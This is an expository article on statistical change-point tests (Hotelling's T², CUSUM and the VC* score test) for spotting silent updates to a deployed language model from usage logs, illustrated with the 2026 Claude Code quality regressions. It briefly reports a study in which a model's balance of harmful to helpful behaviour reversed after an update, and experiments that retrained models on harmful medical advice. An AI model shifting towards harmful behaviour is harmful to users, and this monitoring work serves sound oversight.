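# Detecting silent behavioural shifts in a deployed model with change-point tests whose baseline comes only from pre-update data

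## What is being monitored, and how a sequential change test works

Change-point detection is the branch of statistics concerned with finding when a stream of measurements starts to follow a different distribution. Its best-known methods come from industrial quality control. Users of a large language model face a similar problem, because the company that runs it can change the model or the software around it without changing the model's name. Customers may have little evidence of such a change beyond logs of inputs and outputs. A sequential test checks these logs as they accumulate and raises an alarm when recent behaviour no longer fits earlier behaviour.

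### The Claude Code episode

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, ran into this problem in March and April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that by late April some heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions and a senior AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, lists three causes.

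On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before answering, from high to medium because long thinking made the interface look frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning on every later turn too, so the assistant had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Engineers fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April Anthropic added a limit on answer length to the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation. The limit hurt coding quality, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April. Anthropic had explained the first change in a dialog box inside the product, but in its post it mentions no such notice for the other two.

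Anthropic was slow to see any of this in its own data. It had tested the length limit for several weeks before release, and its evaluations had shown no regression. Engineers found one only when they removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, two of the models behind the product. Staff who used the tool every day did not reproduce the faults at first. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that they were using different builds from the public's. The reasoning bug appeared only in stale sessions, and an unrelated change to the display suppressed it in most command-line sessions. User complaints were also hard to interpret because each change reached a different slice of traffic on its own schedule. The combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent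 decline, which Anthropic could not easily distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

Neither the model's weights nor the API changed. A firm that called the model directly would have had no change to detect, but a firm that logged its Claude Code sessions could have recorded three separate changes, the first two of which overlapped for about two weeks. In other cases the model itself may change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a test in which Kirgis and colleagues queried ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

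A silent update is abrupt, with answers coming from one distribution before it and another after it. Drift is gradual, as when users slowly begin to ask for different things, though Kaplan uses the word for any change in a model's tendencies. *MOSS* (2026) describes a monitoring system for search and recommendation that guards against both. The system's judge model may change without notice between runs, and the scores it monitors may decay gradually as data and user behaviour change. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classifies changes by cause, and lists a provider's silent update and a shift in the inputs as separate sub-classes of one class of failure, model drift. The tests described below assume an abrupt change, which fits software releases fairly well but not perfectly, since companies often release in stages. Logs from one Claude Code user show that Anthropic hid the model's reasoning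 text in 1.5% of cases on 5 March, 25% on 7 March, 58% on 8 March and all of them from 12 March, so the release appears in daily data as a ramp about a week long.

### From logs to numbers

A statistical test works on numbers, but a log is mostly text. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) suggests treating each completed interaction as a record of the prompt, the response and any feedback that followed, and computing from it a score for some property of interest. Such a score is a feature, meaning one numerical measurement of behaviour. Examples include the number of words in an answer, whether the model refused (1 or 0), the mark a second model gives the answer when acting as judge, the number of tools the model called, and whether the user's next message was a correction (1 or 0).

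The Claude Code user mentioned above had many of these. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) reports figures from 6,852 session files. InfoQ credits the audit to Stella Laurenzo.

| Feature | 30 January to 12 February | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|
| Files read per file edit | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file not recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| User interrupts per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |
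| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 21.0 |
| Whole-file rewrites as a share of changes | 4.9% | 10.0% |

The table is weak evidence about causes. Claude wrote the analysis, and the user ran one to three simultaneous sessions in February but five to ten or more in March. The fall in reads per edit also begins in mid-February, before the earliest of the three changes that Anthropic identified. But the table shows how much behaviour an ordinary user can measure without any access to the model, and how closely related the measurements are. For example, an assistant that reads fewer files will almost inevitably make more edits to files it has not read.

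A single overall quality score would be simpler to monitor, but it can miss a change in behaviour. Kaplan deliberately shifted the behaviour of two small open models by training them on harmful medical advice. He found that the change lay in a few dimensions and that one score across all his test questions would have missed it. Bajaj cites a similar case from a study by Pandey, in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation windows while the diversity of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

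A monitor tracks p features at once. Their values at one point in time form a vector, y, which is one observation, and T is the number of observations so far. The operator decides what counts as one point in time, and this choice affects how soon the observations outnumber the features. For example, an operator might log 2,000 interactions a day and compute 50 features from them. If each interaction is an observation, T exceeds p within the first hour. If the operator averages each day's interactions into one vector, T does not exceed p until the eighth week. Martin, Brook and colleagues (2026), in *Variance component score test for multivariate change point detection*, also use one vector per day. Their data come from the smartphones of psychiatric patients, and they simulate 50 features over 30, 60 and 90 days.

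Averaging does make small changes easier to detect, though. The spread of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of items in it, so the average of 400 independent interactions varies only a twentieth as much as a single interaction. A change of a tenth of a standard deviation (the typical distance of a value from its mean) in individual answers, which nobody would notice, therefore becomes a change of two standard deviations in the daily average. In practice the gain is smaller because whole days also differ from one another, for example because weekend users differ from weekday users. Averaging also slows detection. Anthropic's length limit was live from 16 to 20 April, so a test on daily averages would have had at most five observations of it.

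### Two features and an odd combination

Suppose an operator watches two daily averages, answer length and a judge's score. Over a quiet period, length has a mean of 300 words and a standard deviation of 40, and the score has a mean of 7.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The two means, 300 and 7.0, form the mean vector μ.

On days when answers run long, the score tends to be high as well. Covariance measures this tendency. It is the average, over all days, of the day's deviation in length times its deviation in score. A positive covariance means that the features tend to rise and fall together. Its size depends on the units, so statisticians often divide it by the product of the two standard deviations to get the correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1. If the correlation here is 0.8, the covariance is 0.8 × 40 × 0.5 = 16. The covariance matrix, Σ, has the variances (the squared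 standard deviations) on the diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. In this example its rows are (1600, 16) and (16, 0.25).

Now a day comes in with 360 words and a score of 6.25. Length is 1.5 standard deviations above its mean and the score 1.5 below, and neither value is remarkable alone. The pair is remarkable, because long answers normally score well. Hotelling's T², a distance from classical quality control, puts a number on this:

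T² = (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)

(The T in the name has nothing to do with the number of observations.) The formula takes the deviations from the mean and weights them by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix. A deviation in a direction in which the features often vary counts for little, and a deviation in a direction in which they hardly ever vary counts for a lot. With two features the formula reduces to

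T² = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

where z₁ and z₂ are the deviations in standard deviations and r is the correlation. For the odd day this gives (2.25 + 3.6 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 22.5. Had the score been 1.5 standard deviations above its mean, along with the length, the result would have been (2.25 − 3.6 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 2.5. If the features follow a normal distribution and the operator knows μ and Σ exactly, T² has a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom. A value above 2.5 then turns up on 29% of ordinary days, and a value above 22.5 on about one day in 77,000.

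The textbook chapter *Multivariate Control Charts* has an example with 20 groups of four real measurements on two features whose correlation works out at 0.92. A T² chart flags two of the groups, while separate charts for the two features flag none. Separate charts also produce more false alarms as their number grows. One chart with limits at three standard deviations gives a false alarm with probability 0.0027 per observation, or about once in 370 observations. With 30 such charts, each tracking an independent feature, at least one gives a false alarm on 7.8% of observations, or about once every 13 days for daily data.

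T² in this form tests each observation separately. This works for a single anomalous day, but Martin and colleagues point out that it has too little power (the probability of detecting a real change) when the change is subtle and persistent. A change caused by a silent update usually persists, at least until someone reports it.

### Adding up the evidence: the CUSUM

If a shift lasts, a monitor can accumulate evidence of it across observations. The classic way to do so is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. For one feature, first express each observation as its distance from the mean in standard deviations, z_t = (y_t − μ)/σ. Then keep a running total that starts at zero:

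S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − 0.5)

and raise an alarm when S_t exceeds 5.

*Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) explains the two departures from a plain sum. A plain sum of deviations wanders further from zero the longer it runs, even when nothing has changed. Subtracting 0.5 at each step steadily pulls the sum down. Resetting it to zero whenever it would go negative discards old evidence of normality, which new evidence of a change would otherwise have to offset. Once the mean has risen by one standard deviation, the sum grows by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per step on average, so it takes about ten steps to get from 0 to 5.

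The change point is the first observation from the new distribution. In the invented run below, it is observation 5, and the mean is one standard deviation higher from then on.

| Observation | z | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 5 (change) | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 | −0.3 | 2.0 |
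| 11 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| 13 | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| 14 | 1.5 | 5.1 (alarm) |

The alarm comes with the tenth observation after the change. No single value in the table reaches two standard deviations, so checking each observation separately would not have raised an alarm. The total also gives a rough estimate of when the change happened, usually taken as the first observation after the total was last zero. Here the total was last zero at observation 4, so the estimate is observation 5, which is correct.

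The subtracted 0.5 is half the size of the shift that the operator wants to catch. Moustakides proved in 1986 that, with this constant, no other chart with the same rate of false alarms detects a shift of exactly that size sooner. The best constant increases with the size of the target shift. To catch falls as well as rises, operators run a second CUSUM with the signs reversed.

Crosier's 1988 multivariate CUSUM replaces the running total with a vector. At each step, it adds the deviations of all p features to the vector and shrinks the result towards zero. It raises an alarm when the vector's length, measured with Σ⁻¹ as in Hotelling's T², exceeds a threshold.

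### Average run length and detection delay

Two quantities describe how well such a test works. The average run length is the mean number of observations until a false alarm when nothing has changed, and it should be long. The detection delay is the number of observations between a change and the alarm, and it should be short. The threshold trades one against the other. SAS, the statistical software company, publishes values for the one-sided CUSUM with the constant 0.5:

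| Threshold | Average run length with no change | Mean observations to the alarm after a rise of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 931 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 12.4 |

Raising the threshold is worthwhile because each additional unit adds only two observations of delay and nearly triples the time between false alarms. Watching for falls as well as rises halves the time between false alarms, to 465 observations at a threshold of 5, without changing the delay.

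Detection delay depends more on the size of the shift than on the threshold. At a threshold of 5, the CUSUM takes 4 observations to detect a shift of two standard deviations and 38 to detect a shift of half a standard deviation. For very large shifts, it is slightly slower than a simple rule that raises an alarm at three standard deviations. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, another textbook chapter, gives a delay of 2.0 observations for the simple rule and 2.6 for the CUSUM when the shift is three standard deviations. When the shift is one standard deviation, the CUSUM is faster, taking 10 observations compared with 44 for the simple rule. Many operators run both charts together.

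Run lengths are counted in observations, so the time between false alarms depends on how often observations arrive. If each observation is a daily average, a run length of 931 means about two and a half years between false alarms, which most people could tolerate. If each interaction is an observation and there are 2,000 a day, the same run length means about two false alarms a day, so the threshold has to be considerably higher.

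The figures also assume that observations are independent. Bourazas gives an example in which each observation has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before it. A chart designed for a run length of 200 then gives a false alarm every 38 observations. Language model logs are likely to have this kind of dependence because, as Xie notes, users adapt their prompts to earlier responses and one conversation produces many records. The standard remedy is to fit a time-series model to normal data first and apply the CUSUM to its prediction errors.

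### Where μ and Σ come from

The calculations above treat μ and Σ as known. In a factory, engineers estimate them before monitoring starts. They collect groups of measurements, discard any with an identifiable fault, and compute the mean and covariance from the rest. *Multivariate Control Charts* recommends at least 25 groups for one feature and more for several.

Operators of language models rarely have a period of data that anyone has certified as normal. In the Claude Code logs that benvanik posted, the ratio of reads to edits averaged 21.8 in the week of 26 January, then 6.3 and 5.2 in the next two weeks. The analysis includes all three weeks in its "good" period, so it is unclear which of them a monitor should treat as normal.

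A poor baseline estimate can cause more false alarms or slow detection. If an operator estimates the mean of one feature from 16 independent days, the typical error is a quarter of a standard deviation (1/√16). If the estimate is too low by that amount, ordinary days look slightly raised, and by the SAS figures the average run length at a threshold of 5 drops from 931 to 142. If it is too high by that amount, a true rise of one standard deviation looks like 0.75, and the delay grows from 10 observations to 17. With many features, the operator must also estimate the covariance matrix Σ, which has 1,275 separate entries for 50 features.

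More data would shrink these errors, but the most readily available extra data are the latest observations, which may already come from the changed model. Martin and colleagues exclude these observations in their VC* test, while the traditional form of the test includes them. No one has yet published an application of VC* to language models. The operator has to decide which observations to estimate μ and Σ from before any alarm can be meaningful.

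## Estimating the baseline from pre-change data only: the VC* test

When Martin and colleagues test for a change at observation k, they estimate the baseline only from observations before k. Observations from after a change would pull the estimated mean towards the new behaviour and would usually inflate the estimated variances, and both errors make the change look smaller than it is. A baseline from fewer observations is noisier, but they report that in most of their simulated scenarios the noise reduced power less than the bias would have.

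The VC* test was built for smartphone records of the location and social activity of 41 adolescents and young adults in a study of affective instability. It was meant to detect a change in a patient's behaviour within days, so that someone could intervene. The mathematics does not depend on the data coming from phones, and an operator who averages each day's model logs has much the same problem, with many correlated features, a short history and a possible change in the last few days.

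### The model

Before observation k, each vector y_t comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. From observation k onward, the model is

y_t ~ N(μ + β, Σ + δI)

Here β is a list of p numbers, each the shift in one feature's mean. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so δ is a single number added to the variance of every feature. An update that shortens answers and raises the refusal rate makes β nonzero, while one that makes the model more erratic without changing the averages makes δ nonzero. If nothing has changed, β and δ are both zero.

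Testing this directly would mean estimating p + 1 unknowns. With 50 features and two days of data since the suspected change, that is 51 unknowns from 100 numbers. Martin and colleagues avoid this by treating β as random, with each feature's shift drawn independently from a distribution with mean zero and variance τ. If τ is zero, every shift is zero, so a test of τ = 0 is also a test of β = 0. This leaves only two unknowns, τ and δ, however many features there are. A real update has one definite effect on each feature, but treating the effects as random lets the test measure how large the shifts are as a group without estimating any of them.

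Geneticists have used the same approach for years to test whether a group of gene variants affects a trait. Chen, Rubin and colleagues (2025) review its advantages in *A Novel, Variance Component-Based Method for Detecting Brain-Behavior Associations in Neuroimaging Data*. The resulting test of τ = 0 is locally most powerful, meaning that no test with the same rate of false positives is better at detecting very small effects. It also does well when some effects are positive and others negative, though tests that add the effects together do better when most have the same sign. In simulations with brain scans from 399 patients, the paper's own test of this type outperformed a test based on sums in three of four experiments and lost narrowly in the fourth, where every affected measurement shifted by the same amount.

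A silent update is likely to raise some features and lower others. In the Claude Code logs that benvanik posted, files read per edit fell while interruptions and self-corrections rose. An operator could flip the signs of some features so that a decline in quality always raised their values, but that requires knowing in advance how a decline would affect each feature.

### The two scores

The log-likelihood measures how well a set of parameter values fits the data. A score test uses only the slope of the log-likelihood, called the score, at the null hypothesis, which here is τ = 0 and δ = 0. If the log-likelihood rises steeply as τ increases from zero, a shift in the means fits the data better than no shift.

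One rule gives both scores. For a normal vector x with mean zero and covariance matrix V, the log-likelihood is −½ log det V − ½ xᵀV⁻¹x, plus a constant. Adding a small multiple of some matrix M to V changes it at the rate

½ [xᵀV⁻¹MV⁻¹x − tr(V⁻¹M)]

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

Let n1 be the number of observations from k onward, and let d_t = y_t − μ be the deviation of observation t from the baseline mean. For δ, the observations are independent of one another, V is Σ and M is I. Adding up the slopes for all n1 observations gives

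U_δ = ½ [d_kᵀΣ⁻²d_k + … + d_TᵀΣ⁻²d_T − n1 tr(Σ⁻¹)]

where Σ⁻² is Σ⁻¹ multiplied by itself.

For τ, the observations after the change are no longer independent, because they all share the same β. The rule therefore has to treat them as one long vector of n1 × p numbers. The shared β adds τI to the covariance matrix of each observation and also to the covariance between every pair of observations, so M consists of n1 × n1 blocks, each of them I. The part of the rule with x in it then runs over all pairs of observations, and it collapses into an expression in the sum of the deviations, s = d_k + … + d_T:

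U_τ = ½ [sᵀΣ⁻²s − n1 tr(Σ⁻¹)]

Both scores average zero when nothing has changed. U_δ is large when recent observations are far from the baseline mean, even if they deviate in different directions. U_τ is large when they are far from it in the same direction, because their deviations then add up in s instead of cancelling.

### Combining the scores

The scores are correlated, so adding them together would count some of the evidence twice. The Fisher information matrix holds their variances and their covariance under the null hypothesis. Each entry is ½ tr(V⁻¹M₁V⁻¹M₂), where M₁ and M₂ are the matrices M for the two parameters concerned:

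| | τ | δ |
|---|---|---|
| τ | ½ n1² tr(Σ⁻²) | ½ n1 tr(Σ⁻²) |
| δ | ½ n1 tr(Σ⁻²) | ½ n1 tr(Σ⁻²) |

The test statistic for a change at k is

Q_k = Uᵀ J⁻¹ U

where U is the pair (U_τ, U_δ) and J is the information matrix. This has the same form as Hotelling's T², with the two scores in place of the deviations from the mean.

The determinant of J is ¼ n1² (n1 − 1) [tr(Σ⁻²)]². With only one post-change observation (n1 = 1), the determinant is zero, so J has no inverse and Q_k does not exist. The two scores are identical in this case because s is the single deviation. One strange day could come from a shift in the mean or from a wider spread, and there is no way to tell which from that day alone. VC* therefore needs at least two observations after the change, so on daily data it cannot detect an update on the day it happens.

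With two or more observations, inverting J and multiplying out gives

Q_k = 2 / (n1 tr(Σ⁻²)) × [G² / (n1 − 1) + U_δ²]

where G = U_τ − U_δ. Subtracting one score from the other leaves only the products of different days, so G is the sum of d_tᵀΣ⁻²d_u over all pairs of post-change observations. It is positive when the days deviate in similar directions and negative when they deviate in opposite ones. Q_k thus combines how well the recent days agree with one another and how far out they are.

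### An example with two features

Suppose an operator tracks answer length and refusal rate, which are uncorrelated, and measures both in standard deviations from their means. Σ is then the identity matrix, and tr(Σ⁻¹) and tr(Σ⁻²) are both 2. The operator has two days of data since a suspected change. On the first day, answers were 1.5 standard deviations shorter than normal and the refusal rate was 1.0 standard deviation higher. The table gives two possible sets of measurements for the second day.

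| | Second day similar | Second day opposite |
|---|---|---|
| First day (length, refusals) | (−1.5, 1.0) | (−1.5, 1.0) |
| Second day | (−1.0, 1.5) | (1.0, −1.5) |
| Sum s | (−2.5, 2.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| sᵀs | 12.5 | 0.5 |
| U_τ = ½ (sᵀs − 4) | 4.25 | −1.75 |
| U_δ = ½ (6.5 − 4) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| G | 3 | −3 |
| Q_k = ½ (G² + U_δ²) | 5.28 | 5.28 |

When the days are similar, Q_k is 5.28. If μ and Σ are known exactly, about 8% of pairs of ordinary days give a value at least that high, so this is weak evidence. Two more days like these would make it much stronger. They give s = (−5, 5), U_τ = 21, U_δ = 2.5 and Q_k = 30.1, and about 1 in 500 sets of four ordinary days would reach that value of Q_k.

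In the right-hand column, answers were short one day and long the next. This is evidence against a lasting shift in the mean, yet Q_k is just as high. The formula squares G, so it treats strong disagreement between days the same as strong agreement.

This is a known problem with such tests. In *The Use of Score Tests for Inference on Variance Components*, Verbeke and Molenberghs (2003) analysed models in which measurements fall into clusters and the members of a cluster share a random offset. VC* has exactly this structure when its features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, with each feature as a cluster and its post-change days as the members. Verbeke and Molenberghs argue that if a variance component cannot be negative, a negative score supports the null hypothesis and should count as zero. One of their examples tests whether growth rates differ between rats. The best-fitting variance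 in that example was −0.17, which is impossible for a variance. The usual two-sided statistic was 1.67, with a p-value of 0.20, and the one-sided statistic was 0, with a p-value of 1.

In VC*, τ is the variance of the shifts, so it cannot be negative. A one-sided version would drop the G² term whenever G is negative, which would reduce the right-hand Q_k to 0.78. The two-sided form does not by itself cause extra false alarms, provided the threshold comes from the same statistic on unchanged data. But disagreement between ordinary days raises that threshold, so the test loses some power. For δ, the two-sided form is an advantage because it can also detect when a model's answers suddenly become more uniform, which makes U_δ negative.

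### Units and correlations

The model gives every feature's shift the same variance τ, so the result depends on the units of measurement. In the earlier example of answer length and a judge's score, the standard deviations were 40 words and 0.5 points. In those units, if we ignore correlation, a one-standard-deviation shift in the score contributes 6,400 times as much to sᵀΣ⁻²s as a one-standard-deviation shift in length. Hotelling's T² gives the same result in any units.

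The features therefore need a common scale before the test begins. Martin and colleagues rank each feature's values and convert the ranks to the corresponding values of a standard normal distribution. This also removes skew, which matters for features such as word counts. In *The Performance of MCUSUM Control Charts*, Nidsunkid, Borkowski and Budsaba (2018) measure the effect of skew on a related method, Crosier's multivariate CUSUM. They set its average run length to 200 on two normal features. On skewed (lognormal) features with the same means and variances, the average run length fell to 143 with one choice of the constant that the chart subtracts at each step, and to 65 with a larger one. No transformation, including ranking, can make a feature normal if it is zero on most days, such as a rare kind of refusal, because most of its values are tied.

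Ranking a whole series at once also lets later days affect the ranks of earlier ones, so the baseline no longer comes from pre-change data alone. A live monitor would have to rank each new day against earlier days only.

Correlations have a stronger effect in VC* than in T², because Σ⁻¹ enters twice. For two standardised features with a correlation of 0.8, T² weights a deviation in the rare direction (one feature up, the other down) 9 times as heavily as an equally large one in the common direction. In sᵀΣ⁻²s the ratio is 81. This helps if an update breaks a close relationship between features, but it also magnifies any error in the estimated correlations. Martin and colleagues stabilise the estimate by shrinking correlations towards zero, and set them all to zero when there are more features than days.

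### Filling in μ and Σ

So far μ and Σ have been known. In a classic score test the analyst replaces such unknowns by the estimates that fit best if the null hypothesis is true. Under the null hypothesis nothing has changed, so all T observations are equally good and the estimates use every one of them. VC* departs from the textbook here. For each candidate k, its estimates are

μ̂ = (y_1 + … + y_{k−1}) / (k − 1)

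Σ̂ = [(y_1 − μ̂)(y_1 − μ̂)ᵀ + … + (y_{k−1} − μ̂)(y_{k−1} − μ̂)ᵀ] / (k − 2)

Each candidate change point has its own baseline. A test for a change on day 13 uses the 12 days before it, and a test for a change on day 19 uses the 18 days before it. If the true change came on day 13, only candidates up to day 13 have a baseline free of changed days. Both estimators are unbiased (right on average) when the pre-change days are all normal.

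Estimated baselines also make it harder to set a threshold. An error in μ̂ shifts the deviation of every post-change day in the same direction, so it affects U_τ as a real shift would. Even with a perfect baseline, the standard chi-squared table can be badly wrong. For the four-day example above, with Q_k = 30.1, a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom gives a probability below one in three million, but the true probability is about one in 500. The approximation improves as the number of independent features grows, but logged features are seldom independent.

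Martin and colleagues instead set their threshold by permutation. They shuffle the days, recompute the statistic, repeat this many times and compare the original value with the shuffled ones. Shuffling destroys any change point but keeps the correlations between features. Each shuffled series also has its own estimation error, so the threshold accounts for that as well.

The method is valid only if the order of the days would not matter when nothing has changed. Weekly cycles violate this, so Martin and colleagues first regress each feature on the day of the week and test the residuals. Because they have so few weeks of data, they penalise large weekday effects. They chose the penalty's strength by hand to minimise the correlation between days up to a week apart in a few patients with long records. Logs from a workplace assistant would need the same adjustment. A trend, such as users slowly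 learning to write better prompts, would still cause alarms.

Permutation also limits how soon the test can detect a change. Suppose there are nine days of data, seven before the candidate change and two after. The order within each group does not affect Q_k, so there are only 36 distinct ways to split the days. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/36, or 0.028, and the next smallest is 0.056. At a significance level of 0.05, however large the change is, the test raises an alarm on day 9 only if the real split gives a higher Q_k than all 35 others.

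### Running the test day by day

The online procedure starts with a seven-day run-in, which it treats as normal. The test needs two post-change days, and the change day counts as one of them, so testing begins on day 9.

1. Compute Q_k for each recent candidate. On day 9 the only candidate is day 8, on day 10 the candidates are days 8 and 9, and the list grows to seven. From day 15 onward it always covers the seven days before the current one.
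2. Take the maximum of these values and compare it with the permutation threshold.
3. If the maximum is below the threshold, wait for the next day and repeat.
4. If it is above, raise an alarm and take the candidate with the highest Q_k as the change point. Delete all days before it and start again, with that day as day 1 of a new run-in.

Taking the maximum gives an estimate of when the change happened, which an operator needs to compare the alarm with release notes. An older alternative, used in Bayesian methods, combines the evidence over all possible change points. *On Tests for Detecting Change in Mean* (Sen and Srivastava, 1975) compares the power of Bayesian statistics with that of statistics that depend on an estimate of the change point.

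The seven-day window limits how long VC* can collect evidence against a clean baseline. A change on day 20 is a candidate for the last time on day 27, when there are eight post-change observations. From day 28, every baseline contains at least one changed day. This contamination builds up slowly if the history is long. After 60 normal days and 18 changed ones, the oldest candidate has a baseline of 70 days, of which 10 come from the changed model. With a short history, changed days soon make up most of the baseline. An ordinary CUSUM with a fixed baseline doesn't have this limit, so it suits small shifts that take weeks to show. An operator could lengthen the window, but the test would then compare more candidates each day.

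The restart is a problem when changes come close together, as they did with Claude Code. Suppose a firm that logged its sessions had correctly detected the return to higher reasoning effort on 7 April. The new run-in would have covered 7 to 13 April, with the bug fix of 10 April in the middle. When the length limit took effect on 16 April, the best available baseline would have had nine days, three before the fix and six after it. Martin and colleagues' estimates are unbiased only if the run-in is stable, and the procedure doesn't check for that. A firm could reduce the problem by averaging over hours instead of days, if it has enough traffic and can remove the daily cycle.

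### Power in simulations

Martin and colleagues compared VC* with Hotelling's T², Crosier's CUSUM and sample divergence on artificial data. Sample divergence compares the distances between observations on opposite sides of a candidate change point with the distances between observations on the same side. It does not need a covariance matrix or normally distributed data.

The simulated series had 50 features and ran for 30, 60 or 90 days. The change came 2 to 7 days before the end and affected either half or all of the features. One set of simulations changed the means, and the other changed the variances. VC* generally had the highest power in both sets, except among the 30-day series, where sample divergence did better.

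Errors in the estimated variances may explain the result for 30 days. With five days after the change, the baseline has 25 days, and a variance estimated from 25 days has a typical error of 29%, compared with 15% for 85 days. VC* divides by these variances twice, so errors in them affect it strongly, whereas sample divergence does not use them. An operator with a month of daily averages is close to this case, so VC* may not be the best choice.

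The simulation favoured VC* because the simulated features were independent and the test sets all correlations to zero. This correct assumption reduced the baseline from 1,325 numbers (50 means and 1,275 entries of Σ) to 100. Features in real logs are correlated. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5 and the test ignores it, the random variation in G is 3.6 times as large as with independent features, so the sum of the squared shifts must also be 3.6 times as large to stand out equally well. A test that ignores correlations also cannot tell unusual combinations of values from ordinary ones. In the earlier example, the day with long answers and a poor score had a T² of 22.5. Without the correlation, its T² would be 4.5, the same as for an unremarkable day with long answers and a good score.

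The simulations are also weak evidence for the random-shift device itself. For independent features on a common scale, Q_k simplifies to

Q_k = (T² − p)² / (2p) + (R − (n1 − 1)p)² / (2(n1 − 1)p)

where T² is Hotelling's statistic for the average of the post-change days and R is the sum of their squared deviations from their own average. A shift in the mean affects only the part with T² in it, and the part with R adds noise. If both tests used the same μ and Σ, VC* could not be better than Hotelling's T² at detecting an increase in the mean distance from baseline. So if the simulated features had equal variances, VC* must owe its lead on mean shifts to the way it estimates the baseline. That fits Martin and colleagues' main argument, although some of the lead may come from the zero correlations and not from leaving out the post-change days.

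The comparison with the CUSUM is harder to interpret, because Crosier's chart was probably weaker than it could have been. According to Nidsunkid and colleagues, the constant by which the chart shrinks its running total works best at half the size of the target shift, as in the one-feature CUSUM. Martin and colleagues set it to √p, where p is the number of features. For 50 features that is 7.1, which suits a shift of two standard deviations in every feature at once. An ordinary day's vector of 50 standardised features also has a length of about 7, so the chart would erase most of each day's evidence. Their printed formula, however, lacks the square root that turns Crosier's quadratic form into a length. If their program lacked it too, the chart would instead hardly shrink the total, and old noise would accumulate.

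Even a well-tuned CUSUM would perform poorly with so many features and so few days. Chen, Yang and Yao (2018), in *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*, recalculated the delays of Crosier's chart with the constant at ½ and an average run length of 200. A shift of total size 1 took 10 observations to detect with 2 features, 19 with 10 and 27 with 20. With 20 features, even a shift of size 4 took about 7 observations. The delays were the same whether the shift was in one feature or spread evenly across all of them.

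The simulations covered only dense shifts, which move many features a little. The simplified formula shows why VC* suits such shifts. With 50 independent features and a known baseline, T² has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 when nothing has changed. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations in every feature adds 9 to T² after two days, which is within normal variation, and 31.5 after seven, which is fairly clear evidence of a change. If only half of the features shift, the increase is half as large.

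T² can miss a sparse shift. If one feature moves by 1.5 standard deviations and the other 49 stay put, T² rises by 15.75 after seven days, which on average is not enough to reach the 5% threshold of 67.5. Checked separately, that feature's seven-day average would be 4.0 standard errors from normal, above the 3.3 required after correcting for 50 simultaneous checks. Kaplan's retrained models changed in only a few dimensions, so sparse shifts are a realistic concern for language models. An operator who uses VC* would benefit from keeping separate charts for the most important features.

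All these simulations tested complete series for a change, without repeating the test each day. They show the power to detect a change with 2 to 7 days of evidence, but not the online procedure's average run length or detection delay. Martin and colleagues ran that procedure only on the patients' data, where nobody knows when the true changes occurred.

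## Using all the data instead, and what each choice costs

A textbook score test, which Martin and colleagues call VC, estimates μ and Σ from all T observations, including the ones it is testing. VC differs from VC* only in its baseline, so the choice between them depends on whether the latest days improve the estimates more than they distort them.

### The case for pooling

On most days nothing has changed, so the pooled estimate is better because leaving out any observation wastes information. With 30 days of data, the pooled mean of a feature has a typical error of 0.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.20 when only the first 26 days are used.

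Pooling also does little harm when the shift is small, which is when score tests work best. The error it causes in the covariance matrix grows with the square of the shift.

Pooling also helps by giving every candidate change point the same baseline. On day 15, VC* compares seven candidates whose baselines contain between 7 and 13 days. For uncorrelated features, the test weights each squared deviation by 1/s⁴, where s² is the feature's estimated variance. If the data are normally distributed, the average of 1/s⁴ is 4.5 times its true value with 7 days and 1.8 times with 13. Pooling all 15 days reduces this to 1.6 times for every candidate. Dividing by tr(Σ⁻²), as Q_k does, removes only part of this inflation. The oldest candidates, which have the shortest baselines, are therefore more likely to have the highest Q_k by chance, and they raise the threshold that the newer ones have to pass.

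Pooled estimates also make permutation simpler. Shuffling the days doesn't change their overall mean or covariance, so a program can compute the estimates once and reuse them in every shuffle. With VC*, it has to compute a new baseline for each candidate in each shuffle.

### Four baselines

Pooled and pre-change-only estimates are two of four common choices.

| Baseline | Observations it uses | Main weakness |
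|---|---|---|
| Pooled | All T | Includes any changed observations |
| Pre-change-only | All those before the candidate k | Noisy while the history is short |
| Frozen | A fixed initial set | Never improves and may go out of date |
| Rolling | The most recent ones, such as the last 30 | Absorbs slow changes |

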